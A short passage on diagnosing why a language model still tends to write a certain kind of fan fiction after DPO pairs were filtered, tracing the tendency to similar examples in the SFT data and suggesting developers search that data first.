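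After they filtered out the DPO pairs that matched the fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. DPO may have strengthened what the model had learned from those examples, perhaps through pairs that reward fiction in general. Retraining from the same SFT model can show how much the removed pairs contributed, but it can't remove what the model learned before DPO. A developer whose filtering fails should therefore search the SFT data for the behaviour before removing more preference pairs.
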